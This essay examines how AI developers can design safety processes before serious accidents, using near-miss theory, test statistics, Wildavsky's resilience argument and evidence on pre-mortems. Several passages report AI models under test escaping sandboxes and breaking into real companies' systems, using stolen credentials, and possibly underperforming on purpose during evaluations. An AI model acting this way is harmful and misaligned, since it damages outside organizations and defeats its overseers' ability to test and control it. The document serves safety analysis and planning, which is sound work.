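# Designing AI safety processes before the first serious near miss

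## Near misses, precursors and design that comes before them

A safety process is an organization's routine for finding ways its work could cause harm, deciding which ones need a safeguard, and checking that the safeguard works. In aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry, these routines grew largely out of accidents. Investigators worked out what had gone wrong, and operators changed their equipment and rules. Companies building the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a much shorter record to learn from, and some of the accidents they worry about would do too much harm for them to rely on learning afterward.

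Methods for designing safeguards before an accident come mostly from older fields. In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause harm, how, and what stands in the way. Hazard analysis is a search for dangerous states of a system, whether or not anyone intends them. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Organizations can also rehearse failures through drills and staged attacks. How well these methods carry over to AI is unsettled. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI-specific risk management standards predate general-purpose systems, and that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus.

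### From a harmless anomaly to an accident

In an invented example, a company runs the appointment system for a group of hospitals. It uses an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one, to delete old records from a test database. By mistake, the agent's password also opens the live database, which holds the real appointments. Nothing has happened yet, but the company already has a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm. It also has a failure mode, a specific way a system or safeguard can fail. Here, the barrier between test data and live data fails for anyone who has this password.

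In March the agent opens the live database, reads a list of tables and closes it again. An engineer notices the unusual log entry but doesn't investigate. In May the agent sends a delete command to the live database, but the command fails because a backup happens to be running and has locked the records. In June the agent sends the same command when no backup is running. Four hospitals lose their appointments, and some patients miss treatment they needed.

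The June event is an accident because it caused serious harm. The May event is a near miss, meaning it could have caused serious harm but luck or a late safeguard prevented it. The March event is a precursor, a smaller event that shares causes with a later serious one. "Incident" is a looser term for all three, since a safeguard failed in each.

Nobody lost anything in March or May, so a company that looked only at outcomes would treat the two months alike. They differed in how much more had to go wrong to cause an accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), which drew on a workshop of specialists from aviation, nuclear power, chemicals, aerospace and health care, describes a near miss as an "almost complete progression of events" that one more event would have turned into an accident. By this definition, a near miss is a particularly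 severe precursor. In May, only the timing of a backup prevented the accident.

Other bodies define these terms differently, so comparing their figures can mislead. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for anything that could plausibly lead to it. Near misses count as hazards under this definition, so the failed command in May and the badly scoped password would both be hazards. The US National Safety Council's definition of a near miss, which appears in Safety+Health's *Understanding – and avoiding – near misses*, excludes any event that causes injury, illness or damage. That is too strict for AI agents, because an agent can break into a real company's computers and do some damage, yet still stop far short of what it could have done.

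Designers of a reporting process must also decide how serious an event must be before anyone has to report it. Some organizations, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, call an event a precursor only above a set severity, for instance when one safety system fails completely or two fail in part. The National Academy of Engineering committee found that a high threshold leaves unanticipated events unreported, while a low one overwhelms analysts with false alarms. It added that a precise definition may be impossible for a new technology. American state law on AI has set a high threshold, which a near miss can easily fall below. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that California and New York require large developers to disclose a critical safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property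 damage.

### Anticipatory design, reactive fixes and borrowed lessons

Anticipatory design means building a safeguard against a failure mode that the organization has not yet experienced. Suppose that before the agent's first run, someone at the hospital company asks what else its password opens, and the company issues a narrower one. That would be anticipatory design. Issuing the same narrower password in July, after the accident, would be a reactive fix, which is a safeguard that an organization adds or extends because an incident exposed the need for it. A change in May would also be a reactive fix, but far less harm would have come first.

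The safeguard is the same in every version of the story, so an inspector who found it in place in August would need dated records of what the company knew and when to tell which kind it was. AI developers are hard to judge for this reason, because they often describe a new protection without saying what prompted it.

In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach instructions for Dulles Airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported it and United warned all its pilots, but there was no channel for passing the warning to other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made a similar mistake in similar conditions and hit the same mountain, killing everyone on board. The National Academy of Engineering committee describes a similar failure to share a warning in nuclear power. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a stuck relief valve misled operators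 for a time. The plant's managers documented the event and learned from it but told nobody outside. A year and a half later, a stuck valve contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

Had TWA received United's warning and acted on it, TWA would have had its safeguard before any near miss of its own. Read literally, the definition of anticipatory design would cover that case, even though TWA would have needed only the warning and no foresight. Learning from another organization's near miss is evidence that information travels between organizations, but it is little evidence of whether a pre-mortem or a hazard analysis can find a failure that nobody has yet suffered. Learning from others and anticipating new failures therefore deserve separate credit.

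### Where an AI developer needs safeguards

A frontier AI developer, meaning one that works on the most capable general-purpose models, does four things that can each go wrong: it trains models, tests them internally, uses them internally and releases them to the public. During training, the developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs better, and in the later phases the model often practises on real tasks with software tools. During internal testing, staff measure what the model can do, including things they hope it will never do outside, such as breaking into computers. They usually run such tests in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. During internal use, employees use the model for coding or research, sometimes well before customers get it. Perset and Aranda point out that hazards can arise at any stage of a system's life and that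 development alone can cause harm.

Safeguards may differ between these stages, sometimes for good reason. OpenAI (2026) tested its models' hacking ability without the filters it applies to released products, to measure the most the models could do. Other differences have less justification. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored what agents did on its internal coding platform, while models under evaluation ran on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. This is a coverage gap, meaning a place or activity where an organization has not applied a safeguard it already has. Booth noted that, as of July 2026, no law governed the security of internal deployments.

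As of December 2026, there have been serious near misses in containing AI agents, most notably in July, when OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, most of which caused no known real-world harm. There is no comparable near miss on the public record for other feared failures, such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help. The closest material is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported that the company had disrupted five cases that could have supported weapons work but did not see them as a sign of an imminent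 threat.

### Four levels of evidence

A pre-mortem or threat model could work in four senses: it could lead people to list more risks, help them identify the failures that would cause harm, change what they build, or reduce harm, which is its purpose. Evidence for these effects gets harder to obtain in roughly that order. An experimenter can count the risks on a list in an afternoon, but measuring a drop in rare accidents may take decades.

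Success at one level does not show success at the next. A workshop might double the hospital company's list from 20 risks to 40, but if the new entries concern fires and disgruntled staff, the password still opens the live database. Even if someone lists the password as a risk, it may be number 31 while the engineers work through the first ten.

In a 1993 study of NASA's space shuttle, the risk analysts Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck examined the chance that foam breaking off the external fuel tank would damage the heat shield badly enough for the shuttle to burn through on re-entry. They concluded that the chance was high enough to merit attention. Foam strikes were common, appearing on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had usable pictures. But because the shuttles kept returning safely, engineers and managers came to see the strikes as inevitable and either harmless or acceptable, a drift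 that the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. In 2003 foam pierced Columbia's left wing, and the orbiter broke up on re-entry. By a National Academy of Engineering committee's account, analysts had identified the right risk a decade earlier, and NASA had continued to accept it.

A change in what people build may also fail to reduce harm. The hospital company could require a human to approve every deletion, but someone who gets two hundred requests a day might approve them without reading them. The same committee cites work showing that a search for errors sometimes even raises risk, because the intended improvement makes the system more likely to fail.

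Less harm, by itself, is also no evidence that anyone's list was a good one. Good hourly backups would have saved most of the hospitals' appointments in June even if nobody had ever thought about the password.

The levels are also awkwardly dependent, because the clearest proof that a list held the right risks comes when nobody acts on it and the failure then happens. The loss of Columbia vindicated the 1993 study, but if NASA had solved the foam problem in 1994, the study might now look like one more cautious estimate about something that never occurred.

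### Why prevention is hard to credit

A prevented failure leaves no event to count. The absence of accidents is some evidence that a safeguard works, but it is very weak evidence when accidents are rare. Suppose an organization has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, and a new safeguard, if it works, halves that to 5%. The chance of five years without a serious accident is about 59% (0.9⁵) if the safeguard does nothing and about 77% (0.95⁵) if it works, so five such years are only 1.3 times as likely with a working safeguard. After twenty years the ratio is still only about three, and AI developers replace their models within months, so none will run the same system under the same conditions for that long.

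Smaller events are the usual substitute for accidents as evidence, because there are more of them. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) reports that health care has far fewer reporting systems for near misses than for events that harm patients, even though near misses are as much as 7 to 100 times as frequent. A falling count of precursors may therefore show, long before the accident record could, that a safeguard works.

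Such counts also depend on how hard people look, and where. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs, but the testers had designed those runs so that the model could not complete the task any other way. Large developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, as Mills reported, so even a low rate produces many episodes. A developer that doubles its testing or buys a better monitor will find more of them, even if it is no less safe than before. The count means little unless the developer also publishes how many runs it made and what they were like.

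Individual events are ambiguous too. After the failed deletion in May, one engineer at the hospital company could say that the records had survived and the system was sturdier than people feared, while another could say that only an unrelated backup had saved the records. The National Academy of Engineering committee described this ambiguity as inherent in precursors, which are evidence of both safety and danger. It warned that decision makers find the case for a change less persuasive when it rests on precursors than when it follows an accident. The committee firmly believed that precursor programmes often pay for themselves, and its members' experience gives that judgment some weight, but it knew of no comprehensive study comparing the programmes' costs with their benefits.

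A developer that delays a model to build a safeguard bears the cost itself, while the benefit goes to people who will never learn that they were at risk. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) similarly argues that companies underinvest in preparing for failures that get past prevention because the costs are concentrated and the benefits diffuse. Mengesha notes that many researchers expect the more stringent and costly measures to become politically feasible only after harmful incidents or near misses, but argues that institutions have to build the capacity to respond before then, since more severe failures and shorter response times leave less room to learn by doing.

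## The argument for anticipating failures and the argument for learning from them

Building safeguards ahead of accidents costs money and delays products, so a developer needs a reason to do it rather than wait and fix whatever breaks. The argument for anticipation has five premises:

1. Some AI failures may be too severe, or too hard to reverse, for anyone to learn from them afterward.
2. A clean record is weak evidence that a system is safe.
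3. People can find failure modes before they occur.
4. Engineers can build safeguards against those failure modes and test them.
5. Organizations will act on what they find.

If severe failures are possible and a clean record is weak evidence of safety, waiting is dangerous, but that doesn't show that anticipation works. A company could rightly fear an accident without knowing what form it will take, or it could know the form and carry on regardless, as NASA did with the foam. Reasoning and arithmetic help more with judging severity and clean records than with judging whether people can find failure modes early, build safeguards that hold and then follow through. Those are empirical questions, and the answers may well differ between a leaky test environment and a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

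### Failures too severe to learn from

Engineers can estimate roughly how bad a bridge collapse could be, and they know it won't kill a billion people. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that frontier AI developers have no such bounds, and that the leading companies themselves talk of scenarios as extreme as human extinction. The three wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, though they speak only for themselves. They think a disaster on the scale of extinction is very likely, but the argument for anticipating failures requires only that some failures can't be undone. For example, a released pathogen keeps spreading, and a developer can't recall a model once strangers have copied its weights, the numbers that make it work.

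A company could survive and learn from the containment failures of 2026. The most serious case in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) involved stolen credentials and a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Severity is therefore a reason to anticipate some failures, but not all.

Much then depends on whether irreversible failures will have milder precursors, and nobody knows whether they will. If a model that could escape for good is likely to follow models that escaped clumsily and briefly, developers will get a warning. They may get none if abilities jump from one model to the next, or if a model hides what it can do during tests, which worries Collman and colleagues most.

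Developers also have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests noticed the break-ins at the time, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't noticed either. In August, Anthropic found another break-in that had gone unnoticed since January.

### How little a clean record shows

Five years without an accident provide little evidence about a safeguard, but a developer that carries out hundreds of thousands of test runs might hope to learn more by counting runs instead of years. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials with no failures.

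If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A team with 300 clean runs can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 100, and a team with 10,000 can rule out those above about 1 in 3,300.

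Whether that is reassuring depends on the harm. An agent that misfiles a document once in 3,300 runs is a nuisance. But if the failure is a break-in at a real company, a developer that does 100,000 runs a year could have 30 break-ins in that time and still be within the bound.

In its July 2026 review, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a team that ran 10,000 tests and read every transcript would have about a 65% chance of finding no break-ins ((1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). By the rule of three, a team that found none still couldn't exclude, with 95% confidence, a rate of 3 in 10,000, which is about seven times the rate Anthropic found. The team would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in.

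Even this is optimistic, because the runs were not independent. All six took place in environments from one outside partner, which a misunderstanding had left connected to the internet, and four were attempts at the same exercise and hit the same company. Runs could go wrong in this way only in environments that were open to the internet.

Suppose that one environment in fifty is open, that runs inside it go wrong at fifty times the average rate, and that runs elsewhere never go wrong. The average rate is the same as before. But a team that does all its 10,000 runs in a single environment has a 98% chance of a clean record, because 49 in 50 environments are sealed. Spreading the runs over 100 environments would help, but the team would still have sampled only 100 environments. Even if every open environment it tested produced a failure, a clean record would be consistent with 3% of all environments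 being open.

Imperfect detection weakens a clean record further. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. Anthropic learned in August that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, and the incident it then found brought the total to seven runs. BTW Media cautioned against treating 141,006, the scope of the review, as the denominator of a failure rate, since the runs differed in model, configuration, date and opportunity. Because of these differences, the 65% is more an illustration than an estimate, and a developer can't simply apply the count to its next model, which may behave differently in the same environment.

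The premise therefore holds for rare failures, especially those with a shared cause, but not for common ones. If an agent deleted the wrong file in one run out of fifty, a few hundred clean runs after a fix would be good evidence that the fix had worked.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies usually become safer by making mistakes and recovering from them, and less often by trying to prevent them. Wildavsky called the first strategy resilience and the second anticipation. Wildavsky had already made the core of this argument in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the Three Mile Island accident. The letter opposed the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against error.

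According to the letter, the harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. Anyone who has to prove in advance that no harm will come must rule out one hypothetical after another, at great expense. Small organizations can't afford that, so the work passes to a few large ones, which guard against the same dangers in the same way. This makes the accidents they foresee rarer. But accidents that none of them imagined become worse, because their uniform response is likely to be wrong and late, and they have already spent on prevention the resources they needed for recovery.

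Frontier AI is already concentrated in a few large companies for other reasons, so the step about small organizations adds less here than it did for energy. The point about spending applies well to AI. If the hospital company has 40 risks on its list and each takes an engineer a week to guard against, working through the list takes that engineer most of a year. Most of the 40 will never happen, and in the meantime nobody has set up the hourly backups that would have limited the damage from almost any of them. False alarms also erode the credibility of the people who raise them and create pressure to relax standards, as Mengesha describes.

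Wildavsky also objected to adding caution after a risk assessment is finished. A proper assessment already weighs each outcome by its likelihood and severity, so an assessor who then decides to "be conservative" counts severity twice. In Wildavsky's view, that assessor is really protecting a policy they preferred from the start.

Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict what will change and know what to do about it, according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay by the sociologist James Short (1990) on Wildavsky's book and four others. If either condition is missing, preventive measures may do more harm than good. AI developers lack both for many of the failures they worry about, which seems to strongly favor resilience. But *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner 1978) had already said that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe,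 people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

These two pieces of advice conflict when a failure is both unpredictable and unrecoverable. Resilience doesn't help because nobody can recover, and anticipation may not help either if nobody knows what to prevent. Much of the disagreement about frontier AI is over how many failures are of this kind.

One partial solution is to look for safeguards that don't depend on guessing the right failure. Mengesha recommends robust decision making, in which planners test a strategy against hundreds of plausible futures and keep the actions that work in many of them. Backups, a reliable way to shut an agent down and a test environment that really has no internet connection would all do well in such a test. They are also hard to classify as either anticipation or resilience, because somebody has to build the means of recovery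 before anything goes wrong. Wildavsky accepted that the choice is about how to balance the two.

Short's objections are mostly about who learns from trial and error and who is harmed by it. Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across a whole society, but the total may not console people harmed by someone else's experiment. His theory also assumes that a company's short-term interests fit with trial and error that makes things safer, and Short thought this assumption had seldom held up in empirical studies. Many hazards are also old ones that people discovered because governments had paid for careful monitoring of public health, which is itself a form of anticipation.

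### Gradual release

AI developers use a form of trial and error in which they release models in steps, each more capable than the last, and often to a small group of users first. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Testers can't reproduce everything that millions of people will try, so some failures will appear only in use, and it is better that they appear while models are too weak to do great harm. Developers learn from each release what to fix before the next. Wildavsky advised people to "sample the unknown in small doses", and Short accepted that advice despite other objections.

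Some evidence supports the claim that testing misses things. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* reports that, despite thorough testing, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and people got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release. In both cases the developer ran the model on its own servers and could change it. But the Centre draws the opposite lesson from the developers and wants governments to step in before development, partly because a dangerous model can leak or be stolen before anyone decides whether to release it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

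Gradual release works best when the developer can withdraw a model and when weak and strong models fail in similar ways. A company can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, and nobody can be sure that strong models will fail as weak ones do.

The approach also does little about failures before release. The 2026 escapes happened during internal testing, with the usual protections switched off. Anthropic said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found, so even a very cautious release schedule would probably not have exposed the problem.

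### Whether near misses teach

Resilience and gradual release both depend on people learning from small failures. Mengesha noted that many AI policy researchers expect costly measures to come only after an incident, which assumes that an incident would have some effect. Management researchers have tested how people respond to near misses, and the results are discouraging.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Although only luck separated the near miss from the failure, participants judged the manager by the outcome. They gave similar ratings after a success and a near miss, and significantly different ones after a failure.

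In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore found that the choices didn't fit well with ordinary updating, in which each survived near miss is a small piece of evidence that the system is sturdy.

The effect of a near miss also depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who see a near miss as proof that the system worked take fewer precautions against known hazards such as hurricanes.

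These are mostly judgments about imagined projects and storms. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) covers real organizations, US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. It compares each airline with its own record over time, using a statistical method for counts of rare events. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious danger. The data are observational, so closer attention from regulators after an accident could explain part of the improvement, but it would less easily explain the difference between the two kinds of near miss. Madsen told The Daily Universe, in *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), that airlines pay more attention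 to near misses than any other industry in the world. If so, other industries probably overlook even more of them.

The AI record, though short, looks similar. OpenAI's escape in July was dramatic and public, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days after the disclosure. Nobody had noticed Anthropic's break-ins, the earliest of which was six months old by then, so they had prompted no response. A developer that relies on learning from near misses therefore needs a way to find the ones that attract no attention and to make people take them seriously. The second may be achievable, because in three experiments with MBA students and NASA managers and contractors, messages that stressed accountability or the project's importance led people to examine near misses more critically.

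The same research poses a problem for the argument for anticipating failures. If managers dismiss an event that happened, they are unlikely to take a failure that someone has only written on a list more seriously. None of these experiments compared the two, but the research is still a reason to doubt that organizations will act on the failures they anticipate.

### The MIRI critique

Collman and colleagues object to the way AI companies anticipate failures. They reviewed five frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards a developer must have in place. The frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dated from February or March 2025, and OpenAI's dated from December 2023. In their view, these documents imply a much better understanding of the risks than anyone has.

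Collman and colleagues compare frontier development to crossing a minefield. The companies try to avoid the mines they can detect, and some do research on detecting more, but almost nothing in the frameworks deals with mines that nobody can yet detect. Google DeepMind built its thresholds around "foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Meta counted a scenario only if it could identify and simulate a causal pathway. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because the capability was not well enough understood. Collman and colleagues think this is backwards, because a poorly understood risk is a reason for more caution.

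They also argue that developers read too much into test results. A model that fails to do something dangerous in a test may do better with other tools or further training, or may be underperforming on purpose. Tests therefore give a lower bound on ability, but the frameworks tend to treat their results as an upper bound.

As a remedy, they propose that each company publish its estimate of the total risk it is creating, including the risk from pathways it hasn't thought of, along with the most risk it would accept. Even "a 5% chance of catastrophe by routes we have not anticipated" would qualify as an estimate. A company should stop if the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefit.

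Wildavsky would have agreed that no list of dangers is complete. He concluded that people should devote fewer resources to listing dangers and more to recovering from failures, whereas Collman and colleagues conclude that a developer may have to stop. Their conclusions differ because of whether they expect anyone to survive a failure that wasn't on the list.

One reply is that a number for unknown risks would be false precision. No record of clean test runs could support an estimate of 2% over one of 0.2%, so the figure would rest on judgment, and a company under commercial pressure would probably choose a low one. Collman and colleagues answer that a rough guess is more useful than none, because outsiders can challenge it and because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance. That seems right, though it justifies the number more as a basis for argument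 than as a measurement.

A second reply is that practice has since changed. In 2025 Anthropic published an overall judgment that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, assessed that judgment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic has therefore done part of what the critics asked by publishing a risk estimate, letting outsiders examine it and later raising it.

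It is only part, because "low" is not a number and the judgment covers one family of risks. Outsiders also can't check all of the reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on another part of Anthropic's 2026 risk reporting, notes that the company relied substantially on unpublished evidence. The complaint about incomplete lists has also held up. After the break-ins, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release testing had not anticipated them. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that couldn't be solved within its scope, and it thought other gaps were likely to remain.

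## Pre-mortems: assuming the plan has failed and asking why

A pre-mortem is probably the cheapest way to look for such gaps before an incident exposes them. It takes the people already on a project, a few hours and some paper. The usual procedure is the one that the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007):

1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
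3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason for the failure they can think of, especially the ones they would normally keep to themselves.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the group has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

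The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of companies that run US Department of Energy sites, published a fuller version in 2017, based on almost eight years of use at the Savannah River nuclear site. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who will question the team's assumptions. The facilitator describes the failure vividly, including lawsuits, dismissals and colleagues who avoid each other's eyes in the street. The silent writing can last 20 minutes and ends when fewer than a fifth of the people are writing at the same time. The whole team then works out a response to each risk. If the team needs a quick ranking, each person puts three stickers on the risks that worry them most.

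The stickers could undo some of the benefit of the silent writing. Even a serious risk may get only one sticker if just one person understands it.

Several other exercises resemble a pre-mortem. In ordinary brainstorming, people discuss aloud what might go wrong, and the most vocal tend to steer the discussion. Worst-case analysis starts from the most damaging outcome anyone can think of, which for an AI lab might be a model that copies itself to computers nobody controls. A pre-mortem leaves the cause open, so it can just as easily turn up a contract that didn't say who should close a network connection. A red team plays the adversary and attacks a plan or system, usually one that other people built, whereas in a pre-mortem the builders criticize their own plan on paper.

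Red teams can use pre-mortems too. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) describe a red team that Miller led from 2002 to 2007 to review military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon. By their account, the team did a couple of dozen reviews and learned something new from the pre-mortem every time.

### Certainty and safe dissent

One proposed reason pre-mortems work is that people explain an event better when they treat it as certain. A team told to assume its plan has failed has to look for causes, rather than debate how likely failure is. Researchers call looking back on an event that hasn't happened yet "prospective hindsight".

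A pre-mortem also makes doubts easier to raise. Klein thinks many projects fail because people with doubts at the planning stage are reluctant to voice them. In a pre-mortem the leader asks why the plan failed, so giving a reason is a way of being helpful. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers turned out to have a much faster shortcut, which they too had been reluctant to mention.

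McDermott (2023), on a blog of the research organization MITRE, recalls a class in which Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but did not mention them, and only later realized that the silence was part of the lesson.

People who feel safe speaking during a pre-mortem may still hold back if they expect someone to use the list of reasons the plan could fail against them afterwards. Miller and Rosenblum warn that a plan's opponents inside government may misuse the results of a pre-mortem.

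### An example: a test that harms an outside company

Suppose a lab plans to start testing a new model's hacking ability on 1 April, in environments built by an outside partner. On 2 March, twelve people meet, and the leader describes a failure that the break-ins of 2026 have made plausible: "It is September. One of our tests broke into a real company, and the company noticed before we did."

Suppose someone writes that the plan failed because the lab and its partner each thought the other had closed the internet connection. The team gives each reason an owner, a check that can fail and a date, because an instruction like "make sure the environments are sealed" doesn't specify who will do it or how to tell whether it has been done.

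| Reason for the failure | Owner | Check | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab and the partner each thought the other had closed the internet connection | Head of test infrastructure | Try to reach a server that the lab owns from inside every environment; one reply postpones the tests | 14 March, then after every change |
| The lab monitored agents on its coding platform but not on the test system | Head of monitoring | Put a harmless false alarm into a trial run and time the response | 18 March |
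| The only person who could stop the tests was on holiday | Duty manager | Order a stop on a Sunday without warning; every run must end within ten minutes | 22 March |
| Reviewers read only the transcripts that the software had flagged | Head of evaluations | Have a second person read 200 random transcripts and count what the first review missed | 8 April, then weekly |
| The launch date left no time to act on any of these checks | Chief executive | Confirm in writing that a failed check moves the launch | 6 March |

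The last reason is the hardest to deal with because the remedy is to do less or do it later. Klein's procedure leaves the list of reasons with the project manager, who may have neither the authority nor the desire to postpone a launch.

The example shows how to turn a possible reason for failure into work that someone can inspect. Several of the reasons resemble what went wrong in 2026, so the example is not evidence that a team that met in 2025 would have thought of them.

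### The 30% claim

Klein wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", citing a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who recommend pre-mortems have repeated the figure since. EFCOG cites it as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a pre-mortem* gives it as "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which is a different claim.

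As Collins points out in *The premortem*, Mitchell and colleagues' 1989 study compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might. The first group gave about 30% more reasons for the event, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good.

The paper supports only the first of the four levels of evidence, that the method helps people list more risks. It doesn't show whether the method helps them list the right risks, changes what they build or reduces harm.

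### What the experiments found

Collins calls the academic literature on pre-mortems thin, and even the evidence that they produce longer lists of reasons for failure is mixed. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared the pre-mortem with a worst-case exercise in 2017. In one experiment, 72 people each evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task. The two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons or solutions they produced, but they produced different kinds. In another experiment, with 82 people and a more complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons.

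EFCOG has the largest field record, with 39 pre-mortems that produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session and a range of 11 to 60. EFCOG says that other methods produce a fraction of this but gives no counts for them. It also found that 313 (74%) of 425 risks in projects' official registers came from the pre-mortem. This is weak evidence for the second level, because the pre-mortem came first and would have covered the obvious risks, so the later review could only add what was left. EFCOG also didn't report which of the 425 anticipated risks happened.

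Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), whose experiment Collins summarizes, measured confidence, which is not on any of the four levels. They had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then came up with solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

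In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who evaluated a university's plan to make everyone change their passwords after a possible security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem alone or in a group made no significant difference. The effect on confidence may therefore not depend on people feeling safe to disagree, though these students had little to fear from speaking up about a password plan.

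Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident and it leads them to fix something. Neither experiment establishes how likely the plan was to work, so the students' new estimates could have been more or less accurate than the old ones. The rebound is even harder to interpret, because a lab whose staff feel reassured after writing down 17 mitigations is safer only if the mitigations work.

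The best evidence that pre-mortems find the right risks comes from Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016). According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same project, adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The scenario came from a real case in which the planners had missed some serious risks.

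Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as a "quality risk" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Pre-mortem teams found significantly more of these and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding risks the original planners had missed. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the comparison, reports that the pre-mortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests.

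The researchers could do much more than count reasons, because they could compare the lists with something that had happened. But the study used one scenario, and its 101 people made up only about 17 to 25 teams. The participants also knew their field. Engineers have been building torpedoes for well over a century, whereas few people in 2025 had any experience of an AI agent breaking out of a test.

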